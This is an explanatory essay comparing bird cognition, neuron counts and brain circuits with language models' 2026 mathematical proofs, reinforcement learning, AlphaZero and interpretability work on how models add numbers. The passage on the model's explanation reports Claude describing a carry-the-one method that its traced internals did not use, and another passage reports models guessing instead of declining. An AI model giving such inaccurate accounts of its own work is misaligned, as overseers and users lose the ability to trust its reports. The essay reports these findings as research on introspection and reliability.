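Kabadayi and Osvath (2017), in *Ravens parallel great apes in flexible planning for tool-use and bartering*, tested whether ravens could prepare for something not yet in sight. Earlier evidence of planning in birds came mostly from species that store food, and critics suspected that a specialised instinct explained it. Ravens also store food, but they do not habitually use tools, and nobody has seen wild ravens barter.

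Five hand-raised ravens took part, four in each half of the experiment. In one half, they learned to open a box of food with a stone of the right size. The experimenters then showed them the box when they had no stone, and took the box away. An hour later, in a different place, the ravens could pick one object from a tray that held the stone and three useless objects. The experimenters returned the box 15 minutes later. In the other half, the ravens learned to swap a token for food and had to pick the token from a similar tray before the trading partner appeared.

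On average, the ravens picked the stone and later used it in about 11 of 14 trials, including the trials of one bird that worked out how to open the box without a stone. They picked the token 143 times out of 144 and handed over more than three quarters of the tokens they picked. When the delay was 17 hours, they succeeded in 16 of 18 trials with the stone and 23 of 24 with the token. In other trials, the researchers added a small treat to the tray. The ravens passed it up for the stone or token about 73% of the time when they had to wait 15 minutes, and every time when they could use the object at once. When the tray held no stone or token, they always took the treat. Kabadayi and Osvath judged the ravens at least as good as apes at using tools and better at bartering.

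Lind (2018), in *What can associative learning do for planning?*, argued that the ravens may not have thought about the future at all. Lind simulated an animal that learns two kinds of value. One, *v*, is the value of doing something to an object, such as picking up the token. The other, *w*, is the value of meeting the object or situation. After each step the animal updates both:

Δ*v* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *v*)

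Δ*w* = α(*u*′ + *w*′ − *w*)

Here *u*′ is the inborn value of whatever comes next, *w*′ is its learned value, and α is the speed of learning, which Lind set at 0.2. Suppose the food is worth 6 and the trading partner is worth nothing at first. After one successful swap, the sight of the partner is worth 0.2 × 6 = 1.2. After two it is worth 2.16, and after 35, the number of training swaps the ravens had, it is worth almost 6. Picking up the token leads to the partner, so that action gains value in turn. The simulated animal chooses each action with a probability proportional to exp(*v*). Once picking up the token is worth 6 and taking the treat is worth 2, the animal is e⁴, or about 55, times as likely to pick up the token as to take the treat, so it shows self-control without imagining anything.

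Lind simulated 500 animals in the raven experiment and in an earlier one on orangutans and bonobos. The results followed the main patterns in both, although the simulated ravens did worse with the stone than the real ones. A version without *w* took the treat. The simulation also reproduced the ravens' lead over the apes. In the simulation, the ravens led because they had more training and had already learned that the other objects were useless, so their lead is poor evidence of a better brain.

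Earlier the same year, the two raven researchers had answered other critics in *Contrary to the Gospel, Ravens Do Plan Flexibly* (Osvath and Kabadayi, 2018). As Lind describes their position, an animal plans flexibly if it makes decisions about a future it can't currently perceive, in an area where it has no inborn predisposition. Lind's simulated animal meets that definition. *Great apes can defer exchange* (Osvath and Persson, 2013) similarly concedes that an ape may pick a token simply because trainers have rewarded it so often.

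Lind's explanation applies to apes as much as to ravens, so the two kinds of brain still perform equally well. But if Lind is right, they do so using a form of learning that is widespread among animals, and few people would have expected that to need a cortex.

### An ape test for young ravens

The test battery that Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave to children, chimpanzees and orangutans covers a much wider range of skills. Pika, Sima and colleagues (2020) adapted it for eight hand-raised ravens in *Ravens parallel great apes in physical and social cognitive skills*. The ravens indicated their choices with their beaks. In one task, the experimenter hid food under one of three cups and then moved the cups around. In another, the raven had to choose between a whole strip of cloth with food on the far end and a strip with a gap in it. The researchers tested the birds at four, eight, twelve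 and sixteen months old, though one bird stopped cooperating in the second round.

The ravens did as well at four months as at sixteen. They roughly matched the apes at judging quantities and at working out what a person was trying to do. They were slightly worse at understanding cause and effect and at communicating, and clearly worse at keeping track of hidden food. That last result is surprising, because ravens regularly hide food and have passed demanding tests of this kind in other studies. Pika told Scientific American that the spatial tasks may not suit an animal that flies and has no hands.

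That the ravens matched the apes means less if the test battery can't distinguish between species, and there is some evidence that it can't. Macaques and baboons, which most researchers consider less capable than apes, scored about as well on most of it. But four species of parrot scored at about chance level on every part, although parrots do well in many other experiments. The ravens' testers had raised them by hand and the parrots' testers had not, so familiarity may explain some of the difference. Pika and colleagues warn that eight birds can't represent a species and that animals with equal scores may have solved the tasks in different ways.

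The experimenters may also have given the answers away. The person who hid the food often offered the choice too, and a bird could have noticed a glance or a change of posture. But that was also true in the spatial tasks, where the ravens did badly, so they can't have been very good at reading such hints.

Parrots have done better in tests of a single skill. In an invisible displacement test, an experimenter puts food in a small cup, passes the cup under several larger covers, leaves the food under one of them and shows that the small cup is now empty. The animal has to infer where the food went. *Oriental pied hornbills (Anthracoceros albirostris) solve invisible displacement tasks* reports that most of the parrots and members of the crow family tested so far have passed. Among nonhuman primates, only the great apes have passed convincingly, and doves and tits have not passed.

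Amalia Bastos and Alex Taylor (2020) tested six kea, a New Zealand parrot, on a simple form of statistical reasoning. The birds knew that a black token earned food and an orange one did not. They watched a person draw one hidden token from each of two jars of mixed tokens, then chose one of the person's hands. They preferred the hand that had drawn from the jar with the higher proportion of black tokens, even when both jars held the same number of black ones. The sample was small, but the number of black tokens alone would not explain that preference.

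### Many neurons in a small head

A raven's brain weighs about 14 grams and a chimpanzee's nearly 400, which used to be a good reason to doubt such results. In 2016 Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues counted the neurons in the brains of 28 bird species. They broke the tissue down into a liquid containing loose cell nuclei, stained the nuclei that came from neurons, and counted a sample. They compared the totals with published figures for mammals.

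| Animal | Brain weight | Neurons in the pallium (birds) or cortex (monkeys) |
|---|---|---|
| Raven | 14 g | 1.2 billion |
| Capuchin monkey | 52 g | 1.1 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 21 g | 1.9 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 87 g | 1.7 billion |

The macaw has slightly more neurons in this part of its brain than a monkey whose brain is four times as heavy. Across the species studied, songbirds (which include crows) and parrots had about twice as many neurons as primates with brains of the same weight. *Bird brains*, a commentary on this work, suggests that birds evolved light, dense brains because they have to fly, and that the short distances between neurons may speed up signals.

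So the birds lack a layered cortex, but they do have a large number of neurons. The number seems to matter among birds as well. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* cites a survey in which species with more neurons in the pallium more often found new ways to get food. A pigeon has fewer than a tenth as many neurons there as a raven. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques, and Corvids* quotes a suggestion that a surplus of neurons lets an animal learn faster and more flexibly, which would explain why crows pick up abstract rules more easily than pigeons.

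The cells also differ in energy use. Kaya von Eugen and colleagues (2022) measured energy use in awake pigeons and estimated that their neurons consume about a third as much glucose as the average mammalian neuron. A small animal can therefore support more of them. This hardware detail plainly affects ability, and it does so through resources, as we would expect from the middle claim.

Neuron counts alone can't be the whole explanation. A chimpanzee has five or six times as many neurons in its cortex as a raven has in its pallium, yet the two scored about the same on most of Pika's tests. Either the tests are too easy to show the difference, or the extra neurons do something else. Pilot whales have an estimated 37 billion neurons in the cortex, more than twice the usual estimate for people. Neurons also aren't equivalent across species. *Neural Processes Underlying Tool Use in Humans, Macaques,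 and Corvids* points out that birds lack pyramidal neurons, the cells with long extensions that link distant parts of a mammal's cortex, and might need more neurons for the same computation.

### Similar wiring, probably evolved twice

Birds and mammals also have more wiring in common than the clusters in bird brains suggest. Martin Stacho and colleagues (2020) used polarised light to trace nerve fibres through thin slices of pigeon and owl brains. In the sensory regions, the fibres crossed at right angles, in an arrangement that resembles the layers and columns of mammalian cortex. The researchers also injected tracers into pigeons and found a circuit that repeated across these regions.

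The basic circuit has three sets of neurons in both birds and mammals. The first receives signals from the thalamus, a relay deep in the brain, and passes them to the second, which combines them. The third sends the result to other parts of the brain. If birds and mammals had inherited this circuit from their common ancestor, their brains would be two versions of one design, and comparing them would be a weak test of whether different brains can do the same work.

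Rueda-Alaña, Senovilla-Ganzo and colleagues (2025), in *Evolutionary convergence of sensory circuits in the pallium of amniotes*, studied how these circuits form in embryos. They injected chicks, mice and geckos with a chemical that marks cells born on a given day, and later checked where those cells were. In the main sensory region of the chick, the neurons that receive signals from the thalamus form first, but in the mouse other neurons form before them. The last neurons to form in the mouse combine signals, while the last to form in the part of the chick pallium they examined are not part of the circuit. The chick circuit also grows from a part of the embryo that in mammals mainly becomes the amygdala and areas for smell.

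The researchers then compared which genes were active in the cells. Inhibitory neurons, which suppress activity in other neurons, were very similar in chick and mouse. Excitatory neurons, which make up the three stations, had diverged so far that only one type in the chick clearly resembled any in the mouse. In Stockholm University's *Birds and mammals build advanced brain circuits using different developmental mechanisms* (2025), Marco Grillo, one of the researchers, compared the circuits to the wings of birds and bats, which do the same job but evolved separately.

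Two other studies published in *Science* at the same time complicate this. *Developmental origins and evolution of pallial cell types and structures in birds* (Zaremba et al., 2025) also found that birds share most types of inhibitory neuron with mammals and reptiles, and that excitatory types have mostly diverged. But two bird brain regions with different origins in the embryo become more alike in gene activity late in development, so a different origin does not guarantee a different mature cell. *Enhancer-driven cell type comparison reveals similarities between the mammalian and bird pallium* (Hecker et al., 2025) compared the stretches of DNA that switch genes on in each type of cell. It found that neurons in the mesopallium, part of the bird pallium, resembled those in the deep layers of mammalian cortex.

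Some of the resemblance could therefore be inherited. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues think separate evolution is the simpler explanation, partly because nobody has found the three-station circuit in amphibians, but they say their methods can't rule out a common origin.

### When two brains count as different

Thomas Polger and Lawrence Shapiro doubt that multiple realizability is common, and separate evolution alone would not persuade them that birds and mammals are an example of it. Shapiro points out that steel and aluminium corkscrews of the same design pull a cork in the same way, because the metal makes no difference to how they work, whereas a corkscrew with levers and one with a rack and gears pull it in different ways. On this view, two brains count as different realizations of an ability only if they differ in the parts that produce it.

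The six layers of the mammalian cortex may not be essential to how it works. In the reeler mouse, a mutation scrambles the layers, yet most neurons still connect to roughly the right partners, and the cortex responds to touch and sight much as usual. *The Functioning of a Cortex without Layers* compares these mice with birds and argues that bird and mammal brains must carry out similar operations despite their different organisation. If the three-station circuit is what matters, birds and mammals share the same kind of mechanism.

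Separate evolution even supports Polger and Shapiro's view. If two lineages arrived at the same wiring independently, that wiring may be one of very few arrangements that work well. Rueda-Alaña and colleagues similarly speculate that "functionality limits diversity". They also built simple simulations of both developing circuits and found similar spontaneous activity in each, even though the circuits assemble in a different order. The simulations used random networks of a few thousand units, so we can learn little from them about how a raven solves a problem.

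A defender of multiple realizability could answer that the three-station circuit describes how information flows, and so belongs to cognitive architecture as much as to hardware. That seems right, and it fits the middle claim, on which architecture matters a great deal. Crows and parrots can reach an ape's level on some tasks without six cortical layers, a large brain or the same map of regions, though their ability may still depend on particular wiring.

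Reasoning also doesn't require every brain feature that birds share with primates. Parrots have a greatly enlarged relay between the pallium and the cerebellum, and primates have a comparable enlarged pathway. *Parrots have evolved a primate-like telencephalic-midbrain-cerebellar circuit* reports that other birds, including crows, have no such expansion, and crows reason very well without it.

The birds hardly test whether the finest details of brain hardware matter for intelligence, because their neurons fire in the same way as ours and use the same main transmitters. Their brains also contain the diffusing gases and support cells that Rosa Cao emphasises. Someone who thinks intelligence depends on living neurons and their chemistry can therefore accept every result about ravens and parrots.

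### How far birds get

Most of these experiments compare birds with apes or small children, not with human adults. A grey parrot named Alex came closest to the kind of counting that the chimpanzee Ai never mastered. Irene Pepperberg had taught Alex to label collections of one to six objects with English number words. He then learned to say "seven" and "eight" for the written numerals, and learned that these came after six. In tests that Pepperberg and Susan Carey reported in 2012, he correctly used the two words for collections of seven and eight objects without training on them. Unlike a child, Alex did this for only two numbers, after decades of lessons, and no other bird has repeated it.

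No living bird has enough neurons in its pallium to show whether a pallium made of clusters could support human abilities. People have about 16 billion neurons in the cortex, roughly eight times as many as a macaw has in its pallium.

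## Mathematical proofs found by language models

Language models have no living neurons, but in 2026 they solved several mathematical problems that experts had failed to solve for decades. Nobody knew the answers, so developers could not have trained the models on them, and the complaint that developers train models for benchmarks doesn't apply. A proof's correctness also doesn't depend on who wrote it, and a skilled reader or a suitable program can check every step.

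### Points exactly one unit apart

In 1946 the mathematician Paul Erdős asked how many pairs among *n* points on a flat surface can lie exactly one unit apart. Evenly spaced points on a line give *n* − 1 pairs, and a square grid with unit spacing gives about 2*n*. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s math breakthrough played to AI’s strengths* explains that a finer grid gives more pairs. If neighbouring points are 1/5 of a unit apart, a point is one unit from those five steps away along its row or column, and also from those three steps along one axis and four along the other, because 3² + 4² = 5². That gives it 12 partners instead of four. A spacing of 1/√65 gives 16, since 65 is both 1² + 8² and 4² + 7².

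A finer grid gives more pairs only if there are enough points, because otherwise many of the partners fall outside it. With the best spacing, Erdős got about *n*^(1 + *C*/log log *n*) pairs, where *C* is a constant. As *n* grows, log log *n* also grows, but extremely slowly, so the exponent gradually falls towards 1. Erdős conjectured that this happens with every arrangement, and most experts agreed.

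On 20 May 2026 OpenAI (2026) announced that one of its models had found arrangements with at least *n*^(1 + δ) pairs, for some fixed δ above zero. The mathematician Will Sawin then showed that δ can be 0.014. The Decoder's *The first AI proof worthy of math's top journal landed* puts the gain at about one percent for each doubling of the points, since 2^0.014 is about 1.01. The gain is small, but it compounds with every doubling, which the conjecture ruled out. Nobody yet knows the true maximum, which could be as high as about *n*^1.333.

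Nine outside mathematicians checked the proof and published a shorter version, *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (Alon, Bloom and colleagues, 2026). The construction starts from a grid in a many-dimensional space, where each point has *f* coordinates and each coordinate is a position on a flat surface. Some steps between grid points have length exactly one in every coordinate. If we keep only the first coordinate of each point, two points separated by such a step become two points one unit apart on the flat surface.

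The number of points in the construction grows roughly like *A*^*f*, and the number of partners per point grows like *B*^*f*, where *A* and *B* are constants and *B* is greater than 1. A construction with *n* points therefore gives each point about *n*^(log *B*/log *A*) partners, and this exponent does not shrink as *f* increases. If *A* were 100 and *B* were 2, the exponent would be about 0.15. In the nine mathematicians' simplified version, the exponent is about 6 × 10⁻³⁸, which is still enough to refute Erdős's conjecture.

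Grids with so many unit steps are hard to find. The model took them from algebraic number theory, which studies number systems that extend the whole numbers. Erdős's grid corresponds to one of the simplest, the numbers *a* + *bi*, where *i* is the square root of −1. Sawin explains that the natural next step is to pick one richer system and take larger and larger pieces of it, but this only reproduces Erdős's result. The model instead kept the size of the piece fixed and used richer and richer systems. Number theorists had known for decades that suitable systems exist, but few people working on the distance problem knew that theory.

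### A map that sends three points to one

The answer to the Jacobian conjecture fits in a social media post. The conjecture concerns polynomial maps, which take in several numbers and produce equally many, using only addition and multiplication. The Jacobian determinant measures how much such a map stretches or squeezes space around each point. If the determinant is never zero, the map keeps neighbouring points apart, so anyone who knows roughly where an input was can recover it from the output. The conjecture, which Ott-Heinrich Keller put in its general form in 1939, was that if the determinant is the same nonzero number everywhere, another polynomial map can always reverse the first one completely.

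This is easy to prove with one number in and one out, because the determinant is then the slope. A polynomial with a constant nonzero slope is a straight line, so it never takes the same value twice. In higher dimensions, several well-known mathematicians produced proofs that turned out to have subtle errors, according to Monash Lens' *‘hello there the jacobian conjecture is false thanx’*.

In July 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at the AI company Anthropic, posted a three-input counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture that he had found with the language model Claude Fable 5. The map's Jacobian determinant is −2 everywhere, but the map sends (0, 0, −1/4), (1, −3/2, 13/2) and (−1, 3/2, 13/2) all to (−1/4, 0, 0), so the output doesn't determine the input. Its third output is 2*x* − 3*x*²*y* − *x*³*z*, which is 0 at the first point, where *x* = 0, and 2 + 4.5 − 6.5 = 0 at the second. *Formal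 Verification of an Explicit Counterexample to the Jacobian Conjecture* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) confirmed the result with Isabelle, a program that checks proofs. The conjecture remains open for maps with two inputs.

A blind search would have been very unlikely to find this map. In *A digestion of the Jacobian conjecture counterexample* (2026), a post on the blog What's new, the mathematician Terence Tao points out that the determinant of such a map could contain over 1,300 nonconstant terms, all of which must cancel. Each of the three polynomials has only 120 coefficients to adjust.

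Tao also gives an explanation that mathematicians worked out afterwards. Multiplying a linear polynomial by a quadratic one gives a cubic. The cubic (*t* − 1)(*t* − 2)(*t* − 3) can come from three such pairs, because any of its three factors could have been the linear one. But if we know that the linear factor was close to *t* − 1, we can tell which factor it was even after a small change to the cubic. Multiplication is therefore reversible near a given pair of factors, but not overall. The difficult part is restricting it to three dimensions so that the inputs still form an ordinary three-dimensional space, and Tao writes that he has no fully satisfying geometric reason why this works.

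### Proofs that computers check

In the autumn, models settled still larger questions.

| Problem | Open since | Solved in 2026 | Main check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit distance conjecture (false) | 1946 | May | Nine outside mathematicians |
| Jacobian conjecture (false for three or more inputs) | 1939 | July | Direct calculation |
| Local smoothing conjecture (true) | 1991 | October | Lean |
| Riemann hypothesis (true) | 1859 | November | Lean |
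| VP ≠ VNP (true) | Late 1970s | November | Lean |

Lean is a programming language for writing proofs that a computer can check. The local smoothing conjecture is about how sharply waves can focus, and OpenAI described its models' proof in *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* (2026). VP ≠ VNP concerns two calculations on a square table of numbers, the determinant and the permanent. If the rows are *a*, *b* and *c*, *d*, the determinant is *ad* − *bc* and the permanent is *ad* + *bc*. Despite this similarity, computers can find the determinant of a large table quickly, but nobody knew a comparably fast method for the permanent. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reported in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen* (2026) that Anthropic and then OpenAI had released proofs that no such method exists.

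The Riemann hypothesis limits how far the number of primes up to any given size can differ from a standard estimate. On 20 November, Alpöge released a proof made with Claude and written in 17 million lines of Lean. The Lean community blog's *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. Volunteers had confirmed that the code ran without errors and proved the version of the hypothesis that experts had already written into Lean's standard library. Several independently written programs then checked the logic. Two of them come with formal proofs that they cannot accept an invalid proof.

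So we know that the hypothesis is true, but hardly anyone can yet say why. Alpöge said that written versions of the argument ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). Akhil Mathew, who had suggested the Jacobian problem to Alpöge, made a similar complaint about the much shorter counterexample. It can be checked, he told Fortune, "but it would be nice to be able to tell a story" (quoted in Smithsonian Magazine, *A.I. Disproves a Decades-Old Mathematical Idea*). If mathematical ability includes giving other people an explanation they can use, the proof of the Riemann hypothesis is weaker evidence of it than the unit distance proof.

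### How the models worked

OpenAI used a general-purpose model for the unit distance problem, with no special training for mathematics and no scaffold (software that organises a model's search for proofs). The model wrote out a long train of reasoning before it gave an answer. Arul Shankar, one of the nine mathematicians, read the reasoning and noticed that the model spent most of it looking for a counterexample, although most experts believed the conjecture. The model went through many ideas quickly, then worked methodically once it reached the right one.

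Understanding AI reports that the model solved the problem in only about half of its attempts, even with the largest reasoning budget. But one correct proof is enough, provided that someone can recognise it. If attempts are independent and half of them succeed, five attempts will produce at least one proof 97% of the time. Even if only one in a hundred succeeds, 300 attempts will produce at least one about 95% of the time.

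AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system, automates this kind of repetition. A language model proposes pieces of code, a program scores them, and the system develops the better ones. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that mathematicians tried AlphaEvolve on 67 problems in 2025. It slightly improved the best known solution to 23, matched it on 36 and did worse on the other eight. Javier Gómez-Serrano, one of the mathematicians, thought an expert could have obtained any one of the results in a few months.

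The amount of human guidance varied widely. OpenAI released 377 results in October, most of them from a single prompt. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis took months, during which Alpöge repeatedly directed the model. He credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, according to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026). Another mathematician cautioned in The Next Web's *An AI just broke an 87-year-old maths problem* that the Jacobian result did not come from a one-line prompt either. The evidence that a model can work alone therefore comes mainly from the unit distance proof and the October results. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis is evidence of what an expert and a model can do together.

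People also chose the problems. OpenAI tried its model on a collection of Erdős's questions. Daniel Litt, another of the nine, says the best autonomous results have come from working through whole lists of problems and solving some of them. Newspapers report the successes, but Melanie Matchett Wood, also one of the nine, warns that the unit distance result doesn't show how often models have claimed a proof and been wrong.

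### What models inherit from human writing

Language models learn from human writing, so someone who thinks neurons are essential could argue that brains did the hard part over several thousand years and that a model only rearranges what they produced. On this view, a proof by a language model is not evidence that intelligence is possible without brains.

The unit distance proof partly supports this objection. Alon and colleagues write that the argument relies crucially on ideas that earlier mathematicians had published. Victor Wang, one of the nine, thinks the model's reasoning probably drew on papers by Hajir, Maire and Ramakrishna. Wood complains that the model's write-up failed to cite closely related work. Sébastien Bubeck, who leads mathematical research at OpenAI, told Scientific American that the model "did not invent something fundamentally new" (*OpenAI announces AI's biggest math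 breakthrough yet*).

However, the model can't simply have copied its proof, because no one had written one down. Mathematicians had discussed the problem for 80 years, and most of what they wrote suggested the wrong conclusion. Jacob Tsimerman, another of the nine, had briefly tried to build a counterexample from number fields and given up, partly because such constructions take a lot of time and often fail. Thomas Bloom lists what a human would have needed to find the proof: a lot of time for the problem, a willingness to assume Erdős was wrong, a belief that other number systems were worth exploring, and knowledge of a specialised theory. The model had the knowledge from human writing, but it still had to find the right combination of ideas.

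It is harder to say how large a step that was. Timothy Gowers, also one of the nine, suggests measuring the difficulty of a proof by the hints an expert would need to reconstruct it. An expert could try all 2^*k* possible hints of *k* bits, so the difficulty is roughly 2^*k* + *t*, where *t* is the time the expert needs once the hint is right. "Look for a counterexample" is about one bit, although a surprising one. Gowers suspects that the whole proof needs only a short series of hints. Consistent with this, GPT-5.5, a model already on sale, also refuted the conjecture when a mathematician gave it a small hint, and Wood believes that the nine mathematicians would have found a counterexample themselves if someone had brought them together to look for one.

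Gowers also predicted that models would soon solve problems that would be hard to dismiss as easier than expected. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis came six months later, and few people would call that problem easy in hindsight. But it is also the result that relies most on human mathematics. Torres cites a number theorist who said the argument draws on most of the number theory of the last 50 years.

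New proofs therefore refute the idea that models only copy, but leave open whether they could have done anything without the human work they learned from. A mathematician who had never read any number theory would not have refuted Erdős's conjecture either, just as Isaac Strain's men could not live in the forest without the knowledge of the Cuna. Depending on other people's work is normal for human intelligence, so it can't disqualify a model. The remaining difference is that human brains built up mathematics when there was none to read, and no language model has done that.

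### Learning from whether an answer is right

Training on problems whose answers a computer can check relies less on human examples. The model writes several solutions to the same problem, and the training makes the successful ones more likely. The company DeepSeek described one version in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Each solution gets a reward *r*, say 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong, and the training changes the weights according to

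(*r* − average reward) / standard deviation of the rewards

If four of sixteen solutions are right, the average score is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each right solution then counts +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58, so a rare success changes the model more than a common failure does. DeepSeek applied this method to a model that had been trained to predict text, without a separate stage of training on worked solutions. Its accuracy on a difficult American school competition rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. It also began to check and correct its own work, although nobody had trained it on examples chosen to teach this.

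But the model had already been trained on a great deal of human reasoning before the rewards began. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?* (2025), Yue, Chen and colleagues compared models before and after training with rewards. The trained models did better with one attempt per problem, but with hundreds of attempts the original models solved at least as many problems. This suggests that the rewards mostly made the models use good methods more reliably, rather than teaching them new ones. Those models were small by the standards of late 2026, and longer training may add more. Still, rewards can only strengthen solutions that a model sometimes produces, and at the start it produces them because of the text it was trained on.

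*Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024) describes AlphaGeometry, a system that learned to prove theorems without any human proofs. It combined a transformer with a program that applies rules of geometry. The researchers trained the transformer on about 100 million proofs that a computer had generated from random diagrams. AlphaGeometry solved 25 of 30 olympiad problems, and the average gold medallist would have solved about 26. People still wrote the rules of geometry and the language for stating problems. Its results are better evidence than a language model's proof against the objection that such systems depend on reading human proofs, though only for one branch of school mathematics.

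### AlphaZero and games without human examples

AlphaZero, a program from DeepMind, did without human examples in 2017. It learned chess, Go and shogi, a Japanese relative of chess, from nothing but the rules. Silver, Hubert and colleagues described it in *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*. Its neural network took in a position and produced two things, an estimate *v* of the final result and a probability *p* for each legal move. Before each move in training, the program explored 800 continuations that the network considered promising. This search gave every move an improved share, π. When the game ended with result *z* (1 for a win, 0 for a draw, −1 for a loss), training nudged the weights to reduce

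(*z* − *v*)² − Σ π log *p*

The first term makes the network better at judging positions, and the second makes its first choice of moves resemble the result of the search. A better network guides a better search, which gives the network better results to learn from. AlphaZero began with random moves. After four hours of training on thousands of specialised chips, it played chess better than Stockfish, then one of the strongest chess programs. In a match of 100 games, it won 28 and drew the rest. Critics objected that the settings had handicapped Stockfish, but in a later match of 1,000 games under fairer conditions, AlphaZero won 155 and lost six.

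During training, AlphaZero also discovered the twelve openings that people play most often. This looks like convergence, in which separate systems arrive at the same feature because it helps solve the problem. Human players found those openings first, but they are good moves that a machine could find without a human brain. Some of what language models learn from people may also be discoverable without them. A system that had never read any mathematics might eventually arrive at prime numbers, though nobody has shown that one would reach modern number theory.

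Chess suits such a program unusually well because the rules are complete, every game ends with a clear result, and a computer can play millions of games against itself. Mathematics in Lean has some of these advantages, since a program can check whether a proof is correct, but no rule determines which theorems are worth proving. Conversation and medical diagnosis have no comparable automatic check. AlphaZero therefore fully answers the objection for board games, but it gives much less reason to think a machine could acquire the breadth of a language model without human writing.

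Ravens acquired their abilities without human writing, but they have neurons. AlphaZero had neither neurons nor human games to learn from, but it could only play three board games. No system has yet matched a language model's breadth without either having neurons or learning from humans, which limits what we can conclude about how intelligence could first arise. Neurons are still not necessary for doing mathematics now, since the model that refuted Erdős's conjecture used none while it worked. If knowledge inherited from humans explains most of a model's success, that supports the middle claim, that learned content matters much more than the material that stores it.

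### Where the same models still fail

A system that can prove a famous theorem may still be unreliable about ordinary facts. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models questions on many subjects and records how often they guess instead of declining to answer. Its article *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly. A wrong guess does little harm in mathematics, because a proof checker will reject it, but a person who asks about an obscure historical date usually has no such checker.

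*Locally everywhere does not imply everywhere* (2026), a blog post, describes its writer's exchange with Claude in July, two days after Alpöge announced the Jacobian counterexample. The writer asked what mathematicians had believed before someone found it, and Claude replied that the question was mistaken because no one had found a counterexample. Unlike a mathematician, who would remember working on the problem, a model can help make a discovery and have no information about it in the next conversation unless someone supplies it, because the model's weights stay fixed in ordinary use.

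Success at mathematics is also weak evidence about perception or movement. None of these proofs required a model to recognise an object in poor light or pick up a cup, which people can do long before they can do algebra. One reader of Understanding AI noted that GPT-5.5 could refute Erdős with a hint but failed a puzzle that the reader thought anyone could solve. This is one person's example, but it fits the uneven profile that Chilson and Schwitzgebel expected from "strange intelligence".

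These weaknesses may not come from lacking a brain. The guessing, at least, varies greatly between models that all run on computer chips. Artificial Analysis found in October that Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 guessed on 50% of the questions it could not answer correctly, and Google's Gemini 4 Argon on only 4%. Chips can hardly explain such a large gap, so differences in training probably do. Models forget their discoveries because of their cognitive architecture rather than their hardware, since developers could let a model's weights keep changing or give it a lasting store of notes.

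## How a language model adds two numbers

Researchers have had more success tracing short sums through a neural network than long proofs, which take far too many steps to follow. Their work shows in detail how a model can reach the same answer as a person by a different method.

To add 36 and 59 by the usual school method, a child writes one number above the other and starts on the right. Six and nine make 15, so the child writes 5 and carries 1. Three, five and the carried 1 make 9, which gives 95. The child needs only a memorised table of one-digit sums and a rule for carrying, and the method works for numbers of any length. But the child has to do the columns in order, because the tens digit depends on the carry from the units.

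A language model that answers immediately can't write out the addition column by column. Many models treat a short number such as 95 as a single token, so they have to produce both digits in one pass through their layers.

### Two paths to 95

Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how researchers followed this sum through Claude 3.5 Haiku by looking for features, which are patterns of activity that appear when the text has some property, such as a number ending in 6. They found two parallel paths. One path estimates the size of the sum. When a number near 36 is added to a number near 60, it makes answers near 92 more likely. The other path deals only with last digits. When one number ends in 6 and the other in 9, it makes answers ending in 5 more likely. Neither path contains the full answer, but together they give 95, the number closest to 92 that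 ends in 5.

The second path relies on a fact that children also memorise, that 6 + 9 ends in 5. Nothing in the network corresponds to carrying the 1. The first path doesn't need a carry, because it estimates the whole sum, which already includes the units.

The researchers tested this by suppressing features. When they suppressed the feature for "ends in 6", the model answered 98. The tens digit was still right, and the last digit matched that of 9 + 9. But when they suppressed the feature for "ends in 9", the model answered 91, which has no similarly simple explanation.

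The feature for 6 + 9 was also active outside arithmetic problems. One example was an academic citation to volume 36 of a journal whose first volume came out in 1960, which puts volume 36 in 1995 (1959 + 36). The feature was active just before the model predicted that year. When the researchers replaced it with the feature for 9 + 9, the prediction changed to 1998, so the model was not just reciting a memorised citation. Anthropic cautions that its method captures only a fraction of a model's computation, even on short texts.

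### The explanation the model gives

When the researchers asked Claude how it had got 95, it replied that it had added the ones, carried the 1 and added the tens. But they found the same two paths as before inside the network. The researchers suggest that the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations that people had written, but had to learn to do sums internally without such guidance.

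People also explain their decisions without knowing what caused them. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) describes an experiment in which people chose between photographs of faces, which the experimenters then secretly swapped. Many participants didn't notice and gave reasons for choosing a face they had rejected. The paper also points out that people may be able to report information they used in their thinking without having access to the process itself. For example, a person who carries the 1 when adding can usually say so truthfully, because they had to remember the 15 and the carried 1 as separate results, but they can't say how their brain came up with 15. Claude's account is wrong in a more basic way, because it includes a step that never took place.

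Models may have some ability to describe their own workings. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (2026) discusses an experiment in which researchers trained models to make choices according to random preferences, then asked them how heavily they weighted each consideration. Their answers correlated with the true weights at about 0.5. But the training may have taught the models a fact about their preferences, which they then repeated, so this isn't clear evidence that they can observe a decision as they make it.

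### Numbers as positions on dials

Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how models store numbers in the first place. They gave three open models all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. GPT-J got 80.5% right, Pythia-6.9B 77.2% and Llama3.1-8B 98.0%. In all three, the vector for a number *a* roughly followed the formula

helix(*a*) = *C* × [*a*, cos(360°*a*/*T*), sin(360°*a*/*T*)]

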